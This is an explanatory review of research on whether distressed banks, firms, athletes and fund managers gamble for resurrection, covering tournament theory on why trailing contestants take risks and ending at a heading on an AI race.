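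The banks' capital ratios rose only about half as much during the 2008 financial crisis as in the surrounding years. Some of the capital they added came from the government's rescue program, so it is weak evidence of how cautious the owners were.

Ben-David and colleagues checked whether their one-year test had missed banks that gambled, failed and dropped out of the data before the year was up. They repeated the test over a single quarter, with very similar results, and looked separately at banks that went on to fail. Those banks also shrank and cut their dividends to zero. Their capital ratios fell sharply because they were making losses and most of them raised no new equity.

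The study is the best evidence against the idea that distressed banks typically gamble, but it tests milder distress than the theory describes. Roughly four in five of the banks it counts as distressed did not fail within three years. Most were weak but solvent, with a future worth protecting, and the payoff arithmetic suggests that the owners of such a bank may refuse a bad bet. The data also cover only commercial banks, not the savings and loans that made the idea well known.

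Another problem is that banks write the reports these measures depend on. A bank that evergreens its bad loans will show fewer loans in arrears and more capital than it really has, so it can look as if it is becoming safer. Misreporting can't explain all the evidence, since a bank cannot fake closing a branch or selling new shares. Ben-David and colleagues also think it improbable that banks on average cut their visible risks while adding hidden ones.

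Other studies of distressed lenders disagree. The 2019 version of Ben-David and colleagues' paper cites Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen, who found that banks whose share prices had slumped tended to buy riskier assets. It also cites work showing that banks hit by the 2014 fall in oil prices reduced their debts, and that insurers hurt by the financial crisis took less risk afterwards. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap studied Italian banks whose profits had dropped sharply. About a third recovered, and those were the banks that cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. If gambling had been the better way to recover, more of the recovered banks should have gambled.

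### Interest-rate bets in 2022

The rapid rise in interest rates in 2022 produced contrary evidence. Banks held trillions of dollars in long-term loans and bonds, which lose value when rates rise. A bank can protect itself with an interest-rate swap, a contract that gains value as rates rise. In *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) collected data on swaps from 1,288 banks and on other hedges from the filings of 240 publicly traded banks. More than three-quarters of the 1,288 banks reported no material use of swaps. Those that used swaps hedged about 4% of their assets on average.

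Banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which depositors can withdraw quickly, were the most vulnerable to further losses, yet they tended to sell or reduce their hedges as rates rose. Silicon Valley Bank had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4% a year later, shortly before it collapsed. Selling the hedges let a bank report a profit immediately. Its shareholders would then benefit if rates fell, while its creditors and the deposit insurer would bear much of the loss if rates kept rising.

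In *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024), which replaces that paper, Granja, Jiang and colleagues are more careful about motive. They dropped gambling from the title and now write that they "speculate" that some vulnerable banks were gambling for resurrection. Among public banks that reported hedges, the quarter of banks that cut their hedges most reduced them by about 3% of total assets. Only about 100 banks reported hedges, so this group contains about 25, and sorting banks by the change in their hedges will always put the largest cuts in one group. It is more telling that banks with fragile funding and little capital were more likely to cut their hedges.

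Granja and colleagues also calculate that Silicon Valley Bank's sale of its hedges raised the duration of its assets from 3.7 to 5.6 years. A further rise of one percentage point in interest rates would then cut the assets' value by about 5.6% instead of 3.7%. At other banks, duration could grow without anyone deciding to take more risk, because households refinance less when rates rise, so mortgage bonds take longer to pay back.

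It is also unclear whether selling a hedge is a bad bet on average. Selling a swap at a fair market price leaves the bank's expected wealth roughly unchanged and only widens the spread of outcomes. The bet becomes bad on average if one counts the damage from a failure, most of which shareholders don't bear. Silicon Valley Bank's managers may also have believed that rates would soon fall, in which case they misjudged the odds rather than gambled for resurrection.

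Banks hid losses far more often than they sold hedges. A bank that declares it will hold a bond to maturity can keep it on its books at cost, whatever the market price. Banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into this category during 2021 and 2022, and so avoided recording an estimated $175 billion in losses. Only 1% of banks that got less than a fifth of their funding from uninsured deposits did this, compared with over 10% of those that got more than half. As in Japan, the banks nearest to trouble were the most eager to keep losses off their books, which is stronger evidence that they feared supervisors and depositors than that they wanted to take risks.

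Varraso (2025) models the same episode but predicts that banks with little net worth relative to their risky assets take less interest-rate risk to preserve their franchise value, even though deposit insurance encourages them to take more. The model shows that restraint can be rational for a weak bank, but not that weak banks were restrained in 2022.

### When failing banks took their risks

The longest history of failing banks suggests that reckless lending usually comes before the distress. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the balance sheets of 37,361 American banks from 1863 to 2024, including 5,120 that failed. The typical failing bank's assets grew by 34% after inflation between ten and three years before it failed, mostly through new loans, and then shrank over its last two years. From 1959 onward, the share of failing banks' loans in arrears rose by about ten percentage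 points in the five years before failure.

The shrinking at the end agrees with what Ben-David and colleagues found. The boom at the start is harder to classify. A bank that expands its property lending eight years before it fails may be careless, overoptimistic or taking advantage of its creditors, but in most cases it isn't yet trying to escape from insolvency. If gambling for resurrection were the usual road to failure, one would expect growth to speed up after the losses appeared, as it did at many thrifts. (Thrifts are missing from these data as well.)

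The same history does show that failing banks have the opportunity to gamble. Since 1959, insured deposits have flowed into failing banks during their last five years. Before federal deposit insurance, deposits fell by an average of 13% between a bank's last report and its failure, compared with 2% since. A forecaster willing to raise a false alarm about one healthy bank in ten can use published accounts to identify 92% of modern failures a year ahead. Many banks therefore spend a year or more visibly close to failure with plenty of insured money, but most of them still shrink.

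### Companies outside banking

Ordinary companies have no deposit insurance, but their shareholders' limited liability creates the same basic temptation. A healthy company usually invests less when the future is very uncertain, because it benefits from waiting to see what happens. Uncertainty is attractive to the shareholders of a company near bankruptcy, so such a company may invest more. *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) found that, in forty years of American data, distressed companies invested more when markets were more volatile, and that the investments they made at those times created less value.

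This is evidence of risk-shifting, but it is indirect, because Eisdorfer observed how much companies invested and not how risky each project was. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied oil and gas companies, where project risk is easier to see because drilling an exploratory well in unproven ground is much riskier than adding a well to a known field. As companies came closer to distress, they moved away from exploration. Gilje found the same in a natural experiment in which companies' debt burdens changed for reasons outside their control.

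Both results may be right. Gilje's companies reduced risk most when they had short-term debt or bank loans with tight covenants, so their lenders could stop them from gambling. Eisdorfer's sample covered many industries and decades and presumably included companies under less scrutiny. Gilje's evidence is closer to the choice the theory describes, but it comes from one industry where lenders can measure the collateral unusually well.

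### Bankers with something to lose

Owners are supposed to gamble because their losses are limited, but none of these studies varies that limit. Changes to marriage law in nineteenth-century New England happened to vary it. Under the old common law, a wife's money and shares became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take them. At various dates, the New England states put the wife's property out of creditors' reach for couples who married afterwards. Shareholders in national banks at that time could lose their shares and then owe up to the same amount again. A banker who married after the reform therefore had less to lose from a failure than one who married before it, even if their wives were equally rich.

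In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared national banks run by these two groups of men between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital. They were more likely to evergreen loans and break lending rules, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. Managers who married under the new laws were also younger on average, which might have made them bolder, but youth doesn't explain why the effect was largest among those with relatively wealthy wives.

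The study found that bankers take more risk when less of their own wealth is exposed, which supports the theory's premise. They had no federal deposit insurance to encourage them, so differences in personal liability alone can lead to this behavior. There was no sign that more local investment offset the extra risk. The study didn't examine failing banks, so it doesn't show that bankers in a desperate position take even more risk.

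### A cautious average and a dangerous few

Distressed banks can raise their capital ratios on average even if a few of them gamble and cause most of the insurer's losses. Suppose that 90 of 100 distressed banks raise their ratios by one percentage point, while the other ten gamble and see theirs fall by one. The average rises by 0.8 points, which is what Ben-David and colleagues found for 1985–1994. If each gambler eventually costs the insurer 20 and each cautious bank costs it 1 on average, the gamblers account for more than two-thirds of the total cost. The numbers in this example are invented, but losses in the thrift crisis were similarly concentrated. In 1987, unprofitable thrifts in Texas alone accounted for 62% of the industry's losses.

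Ben-David and colleagues accept this point in the 2020 version of their paper. They add that the temptation to gamble may influence even banks that reduce their risks, since those banks might have reduced them further without it. They had written in the 2019 version that none of their results was consistent with gambling for resurrection, but now claim only that the incentive does not dominate on average.

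A rule that works on 95 out of 100 distressed banks may still be expensive if the other five can grow quickly, so the average bank is not the main concern for an insurer or a supervisor. But the large studies suggest that any particular distressed bank is probably not gambling, and a supervisor who assumes it is will close some banks that were about to recover.

### Why most of them hold back

Managers' concern for their careers is an obvious possible explanation for this restraint, since a manager can lose more from a spectacular failure than a shareholder with diversified holdings. If this were the main reason, one might expect privately held banks, where owners and managers are often the same people, to behave differently from public ones. Ben-David and colleagues found little difference, but the comparison is imperfect because an owner-manager may also have most of his fortune in the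 bank. The New England evidence suggests that personal exposure matters a great deal when it is large.

The best evidence is for supervision. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) studied American banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting. Federal examiners are stricter, and some banks happened to get them as the 2008 crisis began. Those banks admitted more losses and paid much less in dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed, and supervisors closed the failing ones about a year sooner.

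Strict supervision also saved the insurer money. Failures under the stricter examiners cost it about 9% less relative to the banks' assets. The average failure cost 23% of assets. Correia and colleagues point out that preventing gambling is only one possible explanation. The banks had also kept more of their earnings, and some may have been healthier when they closed. A drawback of strictness was that these banks lent less during the crisis, including in types of loan that had low default rates.

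Examiners also limit concealment, since a bank that nobody inspects can look solvent for a long time. Correia and colleagues find that corrections to banks' accounts after examinations can explain up to half of the fall in reported capital in the five years before a failure. They also cite work from Portugal in which inspections made banks less willing to refinance zombie companies. In a later revision, they conclude that supervisors close banks mainly on the basis of reported capital, a figure that supervisors themselves partly determine.

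The thrifts had the weakest supervision of any American lenders in the 1980s. In 1984 the Bank Board paid its average examiner $24,775, against $37,900 at the Federal Reserve. The number of examinations fell by a third in the district that included Texas and stayed low through 1985, just as lending there was growing fastest. But formal rules can't fully explain why other lenders showed restraint. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed commercial banks were already reducing their debts in the first period they studied, before most modern capital requirements and early-closure rules existed.

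Gilje's results suggest that covenants restrain risk-taking at ordinary companies, which is part of what examiners do at banks. A bank funded mainly by insured deposits has few private creditors with a reason to write or enforce covenants.

Franchise value fits much of the evidence but has had the least direct testing here. It would explain why weak but solvent banks, which make up most of Ben-David and colleagues' sample, act as if they value survival. It should matter little to a bank that can't expect to survive by being careful. Such banks are rare at any one time, and their accounts are the least reliable, so the large studies provide the least evidence about the owners the theory describes as having nothing left to lose.

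## Why does a trailing contestant take risks even when nobody covers its losses?

A contestant that bears all its own losses can still gain from a bad bet if only first place earns a prize. Suppose the final gap between two contestants is normally distributed, with the laggard 1 point behind on average and a standard deviation of 1 point. The laggard wins 16% of the time. If it could double the standard deviation without changing the average, it would win 31% of the time. It would also suffer more heavy defeats, but a heavy defeat leaves it no worse off than a narrow one.

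The laggard would even accept a worse average result to get the wider spread. Its chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the deficit to the spread, so doubling both leaves the chance at 16%. It therefore gains from any bet that doubles the spread and lowers its average result by less than 1. The leader prefers the narrower spread, because it wins 84% of the time with a spread of 1 and 69% with a spread of 2. It would accept the wider spread only if its average result rose by more than 1. If it already faced a spread of 2, it would give up as much as half its lead to reduce the spread to 1.

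| Laggard's average deficit | Chance of winning, spread of 1 | Chance of winning, spread of 2 | Largest extra loss it would accept for the wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 48% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7% | 3 |

The further behind a laggard falls, the worse the bets it will accept, but the benefit of extra risk eventually shrinks. Doubling the spread raises its chance of winning by at most 16 percentage points, when the deficit is about 1.4 times the original spread. The gain is small when the contest is nearly level or nearly lost. If the bet also requires money or effort, a laggard that is far behind may decline it.

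### Rewards for rank

Economists call the study of such contests tournament theory. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, found that paying workers by their rank in a firm is as efficient as paying them by their output if the workers are indifferent to risk. Most of the theory that followed was also about how hard people work, and the choice of risk came later. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, credit the economist Bronars with noticing in the 1980s that when two contestants can react midway, the leader has reason to reduce risk and the follower to increase it.

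Chen and colleagues prove that in the final stage, the leader takes no risk, however small its lead, and the follower takes as much as it can. The proof holds for any symmetric, single-peaked risk, such as a normal distribution. The follower's most likely result lies below the leader's position, and results further from that peak are less likely. A step down therefore lowers the leader's chance of winning by more than an equal step up raises it, so random movement hurts the leader on balance. If the follower could take unlimited risk, it could bring its chance of winning as close to 50% as it liked, and the lead would be worth almost nothing.

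Contestants can also adjust their risks as they go. *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) studies two players who can change the spread of their results at any moment, but not the average, and care only about who is ahead when time runs out.

### Choosing a different path

What matters is the spread of the gap between the contestants, which depends on both of them. Two laboratories can each take large risks without changing the gap if they are testing the same idea, because they will succeed or fail together. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, used this observation to model research races. Two firms have the same fixed budget. In each period, each firm chooses one of two research paths, and success moves it up one step. The firms succeed or fail together if they choose the same path, and their results are independent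 if they choose different ones. Cabral's example is two laboratories deciding which ceramic to try in a better superconductor.

Suppose the better path succeeds half the time and the worse one 40% of the time. If both firms follow the better path, the gap never changes. If the laggard switches to the worse path, it gains a step with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and loses one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. On average it falls back by a tenth of a step each period. It may still prefer the worse path, because in Cabral's model a laggard has more to gain from drawing closer than to lose from falling further behind.

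The leader, by contrast, would like to copy whatever the laggard does. If the two paths are equally good, the contest becomes a guessing game in which each firm picks at random. If one path is slightly better, the leader follows it more than half the time and the laggard less than half the time, so the gap tends to grow.

Earlier theories explained widening leads by assuming that the two firms earn more in total when one is far ahead, which gives the leader more reason to invest. Cabral holds total earnings constant, so only the choice of path can cause the lead to widen. A laggard can therefore keep losing ground without having worse scientists or a smaller budget.

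The result holds only if the two paths are close in quality, since both firms will take the better path if the difference is large. Cabral's main proof also works only when the leader is far ahead, and versions that apply to any size of lead need extra assumptions about payoffs and patience. Having only two competitors matters too. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader "covers" the other by copying its course, but it can't copy every boat in a larger fleet.

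The laggard's choice may benefit the public by making a superconductor more likely. At least one firm succeeds 50% of the time when both take the better path, and 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time when they take different paths, although the laggard falls further behind on average. An insolvent bank's bad bet usually brings its creditors no such benefit.

### Safe when ahead, risky when behind

A contestant may also be able to choose how much its own progress varies. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. This formalizes the sporting intuition that a laggard has nothing to lose. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds a similar pattern in a race with two stages of innovation. The follower tends to choose a riskier path over a safer one that takes the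 same effort on average, while the leader invests more.

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models players whose choices affect the spread of outcomes but not the average. Each player earns a continuous income that rises with its lead but has a floor and a ceiling. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Near the floor, a further setback reduces income very little, while success could raise it a lot. The reverse is true near the ceiling. An impatient player cares mainly about income near its present position, so a distant floor or ceiling may have little influence on its choices.

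Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both players take risks while the race is close, so that one soon pulls clear. This can make sense when close competition is expensive. Two evenly matched firms in a price war might earn 20 each, whereas a dominant firm would earn 100 and its rival nothing. Each would prefer a 50% chance of earning 100 to a certain 20.

### When the laggard can give up

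A laggard can often leave the race. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, adds this option to a model named after the long, desperate throw that American football teams try when time is running out. Two contestants each pay a running cost, *c*, for as long as they compete, and a contestant who quits cannot return. The safe action moves a contestant forward at a steady pace of 1. The risky action has an average pace of 1 + π, where π can be negative, with random fluctuations of size σ. At any moment, the leader may finish, at a rate λ, and take the whole prize, *P*.

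In Liu's model, the laggard gives up once the gap reaches a certain size, its drop-out point. At any smaller gap it chooses the risky move, however poor the average return. If it played safe, the leader could also play safe and the gap would never change. The laggard would then be paying its costs with no chance of winning, and would do better to quit.

Liu's equations give the point at which a laggard quits when its risky move is, on average, exactly as fast as the safe one. Suppose the random part of a year's progress has a spread equal to a year of safe progress, the leader needs five years on average to finish, and future money is discounted at 5% a year. If the prize is worth 50 years of running costs, the laggard quits when it is 3.3 years of safe progress behind, compared with 1.2 years if the prize is worth only ten years of costs.

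Halving the size of the random ups and downs halves how far the laggard can fall behind before it gives up. Without any randomness, it would quit as soon as it fell behind, as in many older models of patent races. The lower the risky move's average pace, the sooner the laggard gives up, but until then it will take even terrible gambles if it has no others.

A faster leader can raise or lower the drop-out point, because an earlier finish brings the prize nearer but leaves the laggard less time to catch up. With a prize worth 50 years of costs, the drop-out point is 2.3 years if the leader needs 20 years on average to finish, 3.3 years if it needs five, and 2.7 years if it needs one.

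The drop-out point resembles the level of debt at which a bank's bet can no longer rescue its owners, except that Liu's laggard saves its running costs by quitting. The laggards that gamble are those close enough to the leader to hope to catch up. A contestant that can't leave, or has already paid most of its costs, may keep gambling at gaps where Liu's laggard would have quit.

Whether the leader gambles depends on how much faster the risky move is, on average, than the safe one. If it is no faster, the leader never uses it. If it is much faster, both contestants always use it. If it is only somewhat faster, the leader plays safe while its lead is small and switches to the risky move when the laggard is close to quitting. Driving the laggard out would make victory certain, and a leader that far ahead can withstand a setback. Liu calls this a preemptive motive.

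In the example with the larger prize, the leader always uses the risky move if it is at least 25% faster on average. If the move is 10% faster, the leader uses it only when the laggard is within about 0.85 years of its drop-out point. Leaders in the model don't take bets that slow them down on average, but many real shortcuts are both faster and riskier. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development was the faster option, and being ahead tended to reduce unsafe choices.

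The model's result is stark partly because of its assumptions. Safe progress is perfectly steady, so a laggard can't catch up without gambling, even if it is only a day behind. In the basic version, it also can't win while behind and gets nothing for coming second. Liu relaxes the last two assumptions in an extension on dividing prizes. The proof that contestants must behave this way covers only equilibria that satisfy the standard equations for such games, and Liu doesn't settle whether other equilibria exist.

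### When leaders take more risk

A laggard gains from a risk only if the leader doesn't take the same risk. Taylor (2003), in *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments*, analyzes a contest between two fund managers who choose between a safe and a risky investment. Contrary to the usual prediction, the leader gambles to protect its lead because it expects the laggard to gamble.

Suppose one of two competing managers is ahead by 1. Each can hold either cash, which earns nothing, or the same basket of shares, which earns 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. If both make the same choice, the leader is sure to win. If only the trailing manager holds shares, that manager wins if they rise by more than 1, a 31% chance. If only the trailing manager holds cash, that manager wins if shares fall by more than 1, a 7% chance.

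The leader wants to match the laggard's choice and the laggard wants to avoid a match, so neither manager should be predictable. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with the leader holding shares 82% of the time and the laggard 18%. The leader mostly blocks the laggard's best route to victory, and the laggard mostly holds cash and hopes for a crash. The laggard is still accepting a lower average return to be different, just as in Cabral's research race, even though the leader would look like the gambler if risk were measured by the volatility of each portfolio.

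In a model by Basak and Makarov, too, leaders hold more volatile portfolios than laggards when managers cannot sell shares short. Chen and colleagues point out that a laggard has no reason to take a market-wide risk that the leader can copy. It would do better with a risk of its own, such as a large holding in a few obscure companies. Taylor's reversal is therefore most plausible where laggards have few such risks to choose from.

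Many risks are only partly correlated. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, modeled a two-person contest with every possible degree of correlation between the contestants' risks. They found that behavior depends heavily on the correlation and on the size of the lead. If a laggard takes a gamble with a spread of 1 and the leader plays safe, the gap between them has a spread of 1. If the leader also takes a gamble with a spread of 1, the spread of the gap becomes √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the gambles' results. This is less than 1 when ρ is above one half, so the leader then protects its lead better by gambling too.

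Contestants may take large risks even when nobody is behind. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let the contestants in Lazear and Rosen's model choose both their effort and their level of risk, and found that they take too much risk and work too little. Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, explain that more risk makes effort matter less to the result, so both contestants can work less.

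Suppose two contestants are level and the prize is worth 1,000. If the final gap between them has a spread of 10, a unit of extra effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, which is worth 40. If the spread is 100, the same effort is worth only 4, so both contestants work less, though each still wins half the time. The prize structure causes this, and Hvide finds that giving the top prize to the most moderate result instead can restore low risk and hard work. High risk in a winner-take-all contest is therefore poor evidence of desperation unless the contestants who are behind take more risk than the rest.

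Jacober and Santos-Pinto also show that contestants' beliefs about their position can matter more than their actual position. When two equally able contestants each believe they are much better than the other, both may choose low risk so that luck doesn't spoil their supposed advantage. By the same reasoning, a trailing contestant that wrongly thinks it is ahead may play safe, and a leader that wrongly thinks it is behind may gamble.

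### Conditions for the standard result

The prediction that leaders play safe and laggards gamble is most reliable when there are only two contestants. With more, the leader has to worry that any one of its rivals will get lucky. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of two tied rivals, each gambling with a spread of 1, wins 34% of the time if it plays safe and 39% if it takes an independent gamble of the same size. With a lead of 1, it wins 71% of the time if it plays safe and 63% if it gambles. Playing safe becomes the better choice when the lead is just over 0.5, whereas against a single rival it is better with any lead.

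Chen and colleagues prove the general version of this result. With three or more contestants of equal ability, all of them start at maximum risk, because whoever gets ahead gains the option of playing safe later. In the final stage, the trailing contestants stay at maximum risk, and only a leader who is far enough ahead reduces its risk. A trailing contestant may therefore take more risk than the leader without having increased its own.

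Contestants should also take more risk when a smaller share of them win a prize, according to theoretical work cited by Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*. If nine out of ten contestants win something, taking more risk mainly increases the chance of coming last.

A trailing contestant with plenty of time left may do better to wait before taking risks. Suppose luck moves the score gap with a standard deviation of 1 point per round, and a riskier style doubles that but loses 0.1 points per round on average. With one round to go, a contestant who is 1 point behind raises its chance of winning from 16% to 29% by switching to the riskier style. With 16 rounds to go, the ordinary style gives it a 40% chance, because the total standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Using the riskier style throughout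 would lower that chance to 37%. The contestant should start with the ordinary style and switch only if it is still behind near the end.

A heavy defeat may carry an extra penalty. Suppose that, in the original example, a manager who is 1 behind loses his job if he finishes more than 3 behind. Doubling the spread raises his chance of winning by 15 percentage points, but it also raises his chance of dismissal from 2% to 16%. He should not take the extra risk if losing his job would hurt him more than about 1.1 times as much as winning would help him. *Termination Risk, Multiple Managers and Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2003) argues that fear of dismissal restrains fund managers at the bottom, while managers just behind the top have more incentive to take risks.

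Finally, the laggard may have an easier way to catch up. A contestant that is 1 behind can raise its chance of winning from 16% to 31% either by closing half the gap or by doubling the spread. If it could easily close half the gap through hard work, a larger budget or copying the leader's methods, it has less need to gamble. *Two Ways to the Top* examines when innovators are better off choosing "crazy" techniques over standard ones, given that the costs of each may depend on an innovator's circumstances. Even after halving its deficit, the laggard would still be tempted to gamble, because doubling the spread would raise its chance from 31% to 40%, though it would now accept an average loss of at most 0.5 to do so.

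## Do people and organisations take more risk when they are behind?

Weightlifters publicly announce each weight before trying to lift it, so researchers can see how much risk they choose to take. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used these announcements to study 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. An athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt at each counts toward the final score. A heavier bar adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. On the third attempt, athletes succeed only 40% of the time in one lift and 32% in the other.

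A public board shows every result, so athletes know their rank when they choose the next weight. On average, an athlete's best and worst ranks during a single competition are about six places apart. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore compare the weights one athlete chose at different ranks on the same day, so differences in strength between athletes did not affect the comparison.

Leaders chose the most cautious weights. Announced weights rose steadily from first place to sixth and then fell, and from about seventeenth place down they were no higher than the leader's. In the simpler comparisons, athletes in sixth place asked for 0.65 to 0.89 kg more than when they were first. Once Genakos and Pagliero allowed for the effect of earlier attempts on rank, the difference was at least 1.8 kg, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The theory predicts the decline after sixth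 place for contestants who are almost out of contention.

Athletes seemed to respond to the prizes too. The largest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second place (0.4 kg) and between third and fourth (0.24 kg). Only the top three win medals, so dropping from third to fourth means losing one. Athletes also asked for 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival above was close and the rival below was far away, and 1.2 kg less when it was the other way round.

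A heavier attempt can still be the better bet, depending on what the athlete has already lifted. Suppose a lifter has a 50% chance of lifting 150 kg and a 47.8% chance of lifting 151.8 kg. If the lifter has no successful attempt yet, going heavier lowers the average result from 75 kg to 72.6 kg. If the lifter has already managed 147 kg, going heavier raises the average improvement from 1.5 kg to 2.3 kg. The study is clear evidence that athletes just behind the leaders accept a higher chance of failure, but weaker evidence that they accept a worse average result.

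Leaders may also have chosen lighter bars because they expected to be nervous, and not only because they had a lead to protect. At the same announced weight, an athlete was at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the most likely cause is psychological pressure, which would also explain why athletes did worse at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships.

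Amateurs also respond to rivals, even without prize money. In *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, Nishihata and Otani (2024) found that lifters in official bench press competitions attempted heavier weights when a rival was close ahead. They did the same when a rival was close behind, so a threatened lead may encourage risk instead of caution. Lifters trying to overtake someone also failed more often.

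Other sports provide less support. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* found no evidence that, in two-stage contests between professional teams, the team behind takes more risk in the final stage. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, analyzed 4,776 professional darts matches and found that the weaker player's scoring declined as the gap in ability widened. Darts scores measure performance, not risk, but the result suggests that some underdogs become discouraged.

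### Fund managers at mid-year

Mutual funds compete for investors' money, and investors favor recent winners. In Chen and colleagues' data, new money enlarged the top-performing 5% of funds by nearly 12% over the following year, while funds in the middle gained much less. Managers' fees are usually proportional to fund size, so this pattern gives them a convex payoff. A manager who is behind in June might therefore take more risk to try to finish the year near the top.

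Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether trailing fund managers take more risk, using 334 growth-oriented American funds between 1976 and 1991. They compared the volatility of each fund's returns before and after mid-year. Volatility rose more among funds that were losing at that point than among those that were winning, and the paper became the standard evidence that trailing managers gamble.

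The result disappeared when Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, so volatility estimates based on them are typically wrong by about a third, compared with about 6% for daily returns. Busse also found a bias in the monthly figures. If a fund's gains and losses tend to carry over from one day to the next, its monthly returns will vary more than its daily returns suggest, and a change in this tendency can look like a change in risk. But Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, cite research in which monthly tests were less sensitive to this carry-over than daily ones.

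Chen and colleagues used daily returns from a much larger sample of 58,419 yearly fund observations from 1999 to 2022. They defined leaders as the top fifth of funds in each category at mid-year and laggards as the bottom fifth. In the second half of the year, leaders reduced their volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle did. Laggards reduced theirs by 0.34 points more than the middle group, although the theory predicts that they would keep it high. The 0.08-point gap between leaders and laggards was very small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20%.

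Chen and colleagues' results suggest that laggards may have looked bolder in the 1996 study only because leaders had become more cautious. Leaders with larger leads cut their risk more. The median leader was 1.53 percentage points above the cutoff for the top fifth, while a fund at the 95th percentile of leaders was 3.35 points above it. The estimates imply that the fund with the larger lead cut its volatility by about 1.1 points more. Leaders also became more cautious as the end of the year approached, which is when a lead is easiest to protect.

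Some of these changes may have happened without any decision. Funds that take a lot of risk are more likely to be at the top or bottom by June. If their volatility later drifts back toward normal, both groups will appear to have become more careful. Chen and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the size of a fund's lead affected its volatility more than the size of its deficit did. That argument is more convincing for the leaders than for the laggards, whose volatility fell only slightly.

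A manager who is behind may also want to avoid being fired. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1998) found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs after poor recent performance, especially if they were young. Younger managers were also more likely to lose their jobs if their funds' risk differed from the norm. A manager whose bold bet fails can therefore lose their job as well as this year's bonus.

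Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, found that managers who were behind at mid-year reduced their risk relative to the leaders when the danger of dismissal mattered more than the bonus, and increased it when their jobs were fairly safe. The French newspaper Les Echos (2008) reported that, in this research, laggards took more risk in rising markets because they thought they were unlikely to be fired and wanted to recover their bonuses.

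This could help explain why studies of different periods disagree, since averaging over good and bad markets can hide two opposite responses. Even so, researchers haven't settled the overall pattern. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* found that managers who were far ahead or far behind were more likely to increase their risk, whereas Chen and colleagues found that both groups reduced it. *Fund Flows* also found that managers in greater danger of losing their jobs took less risk, other things being equal, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the same danger made the managers who were behind in their study cautious.

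### Contests in the laboratory

Nieken and Sliwka tested their model of correlated gambles in the laboratory, where, unlike in studies of fund managers, the experimenter can set the prize and the odds. Their subjects mostly behaved as the model predicted.

Brookins and colleagues review several other experiments. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014) and Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) both found that leaders play safe while followers take more risk. Vandegrift and Brown (2003) found that less able players were more likely to choose risky strategies, but only when the task was simple. In an experiment by Nieken (2010), theory predicted that subjects would choose the highest risk available and put in less effort when luck mattered more. They did put in less effort, but they did not choose the highest risk.

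People also take risks in contests where risk-taking doesn't help them. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017) designed a tournament in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Subjects took some anyway, and took more when there were more competitors or when they had seen how much the previous winner earned.

Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler (2014) asked subjects to choose investment portfolios and told them how they ranked. Those who were behind preferred investments with a small chance of a very large gain, while those who were ahead preferred investments with frequent small gains and rare large losses. Both groups did so even when their pay didn't depend on their rank. Brookins and colleagues take this as a sign that people care about their position for social reasons and not just for the money.

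In their own experiment, Brookins and colleagues studied a less obvious way to take risks, which is to skip checks. Each subject saw 15 face-down cards, each red or green, and had to guess which color was in the majority. Turning over more cards made a guess more accurate but left less time for other guesses. When subjects knew nothing about their peers, those in a competition checked more cards than those paid for their own results, but when subjects could see their peers' methods and scores, those in a competition checked fewer.

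### An AI race with a rule that spares the loser

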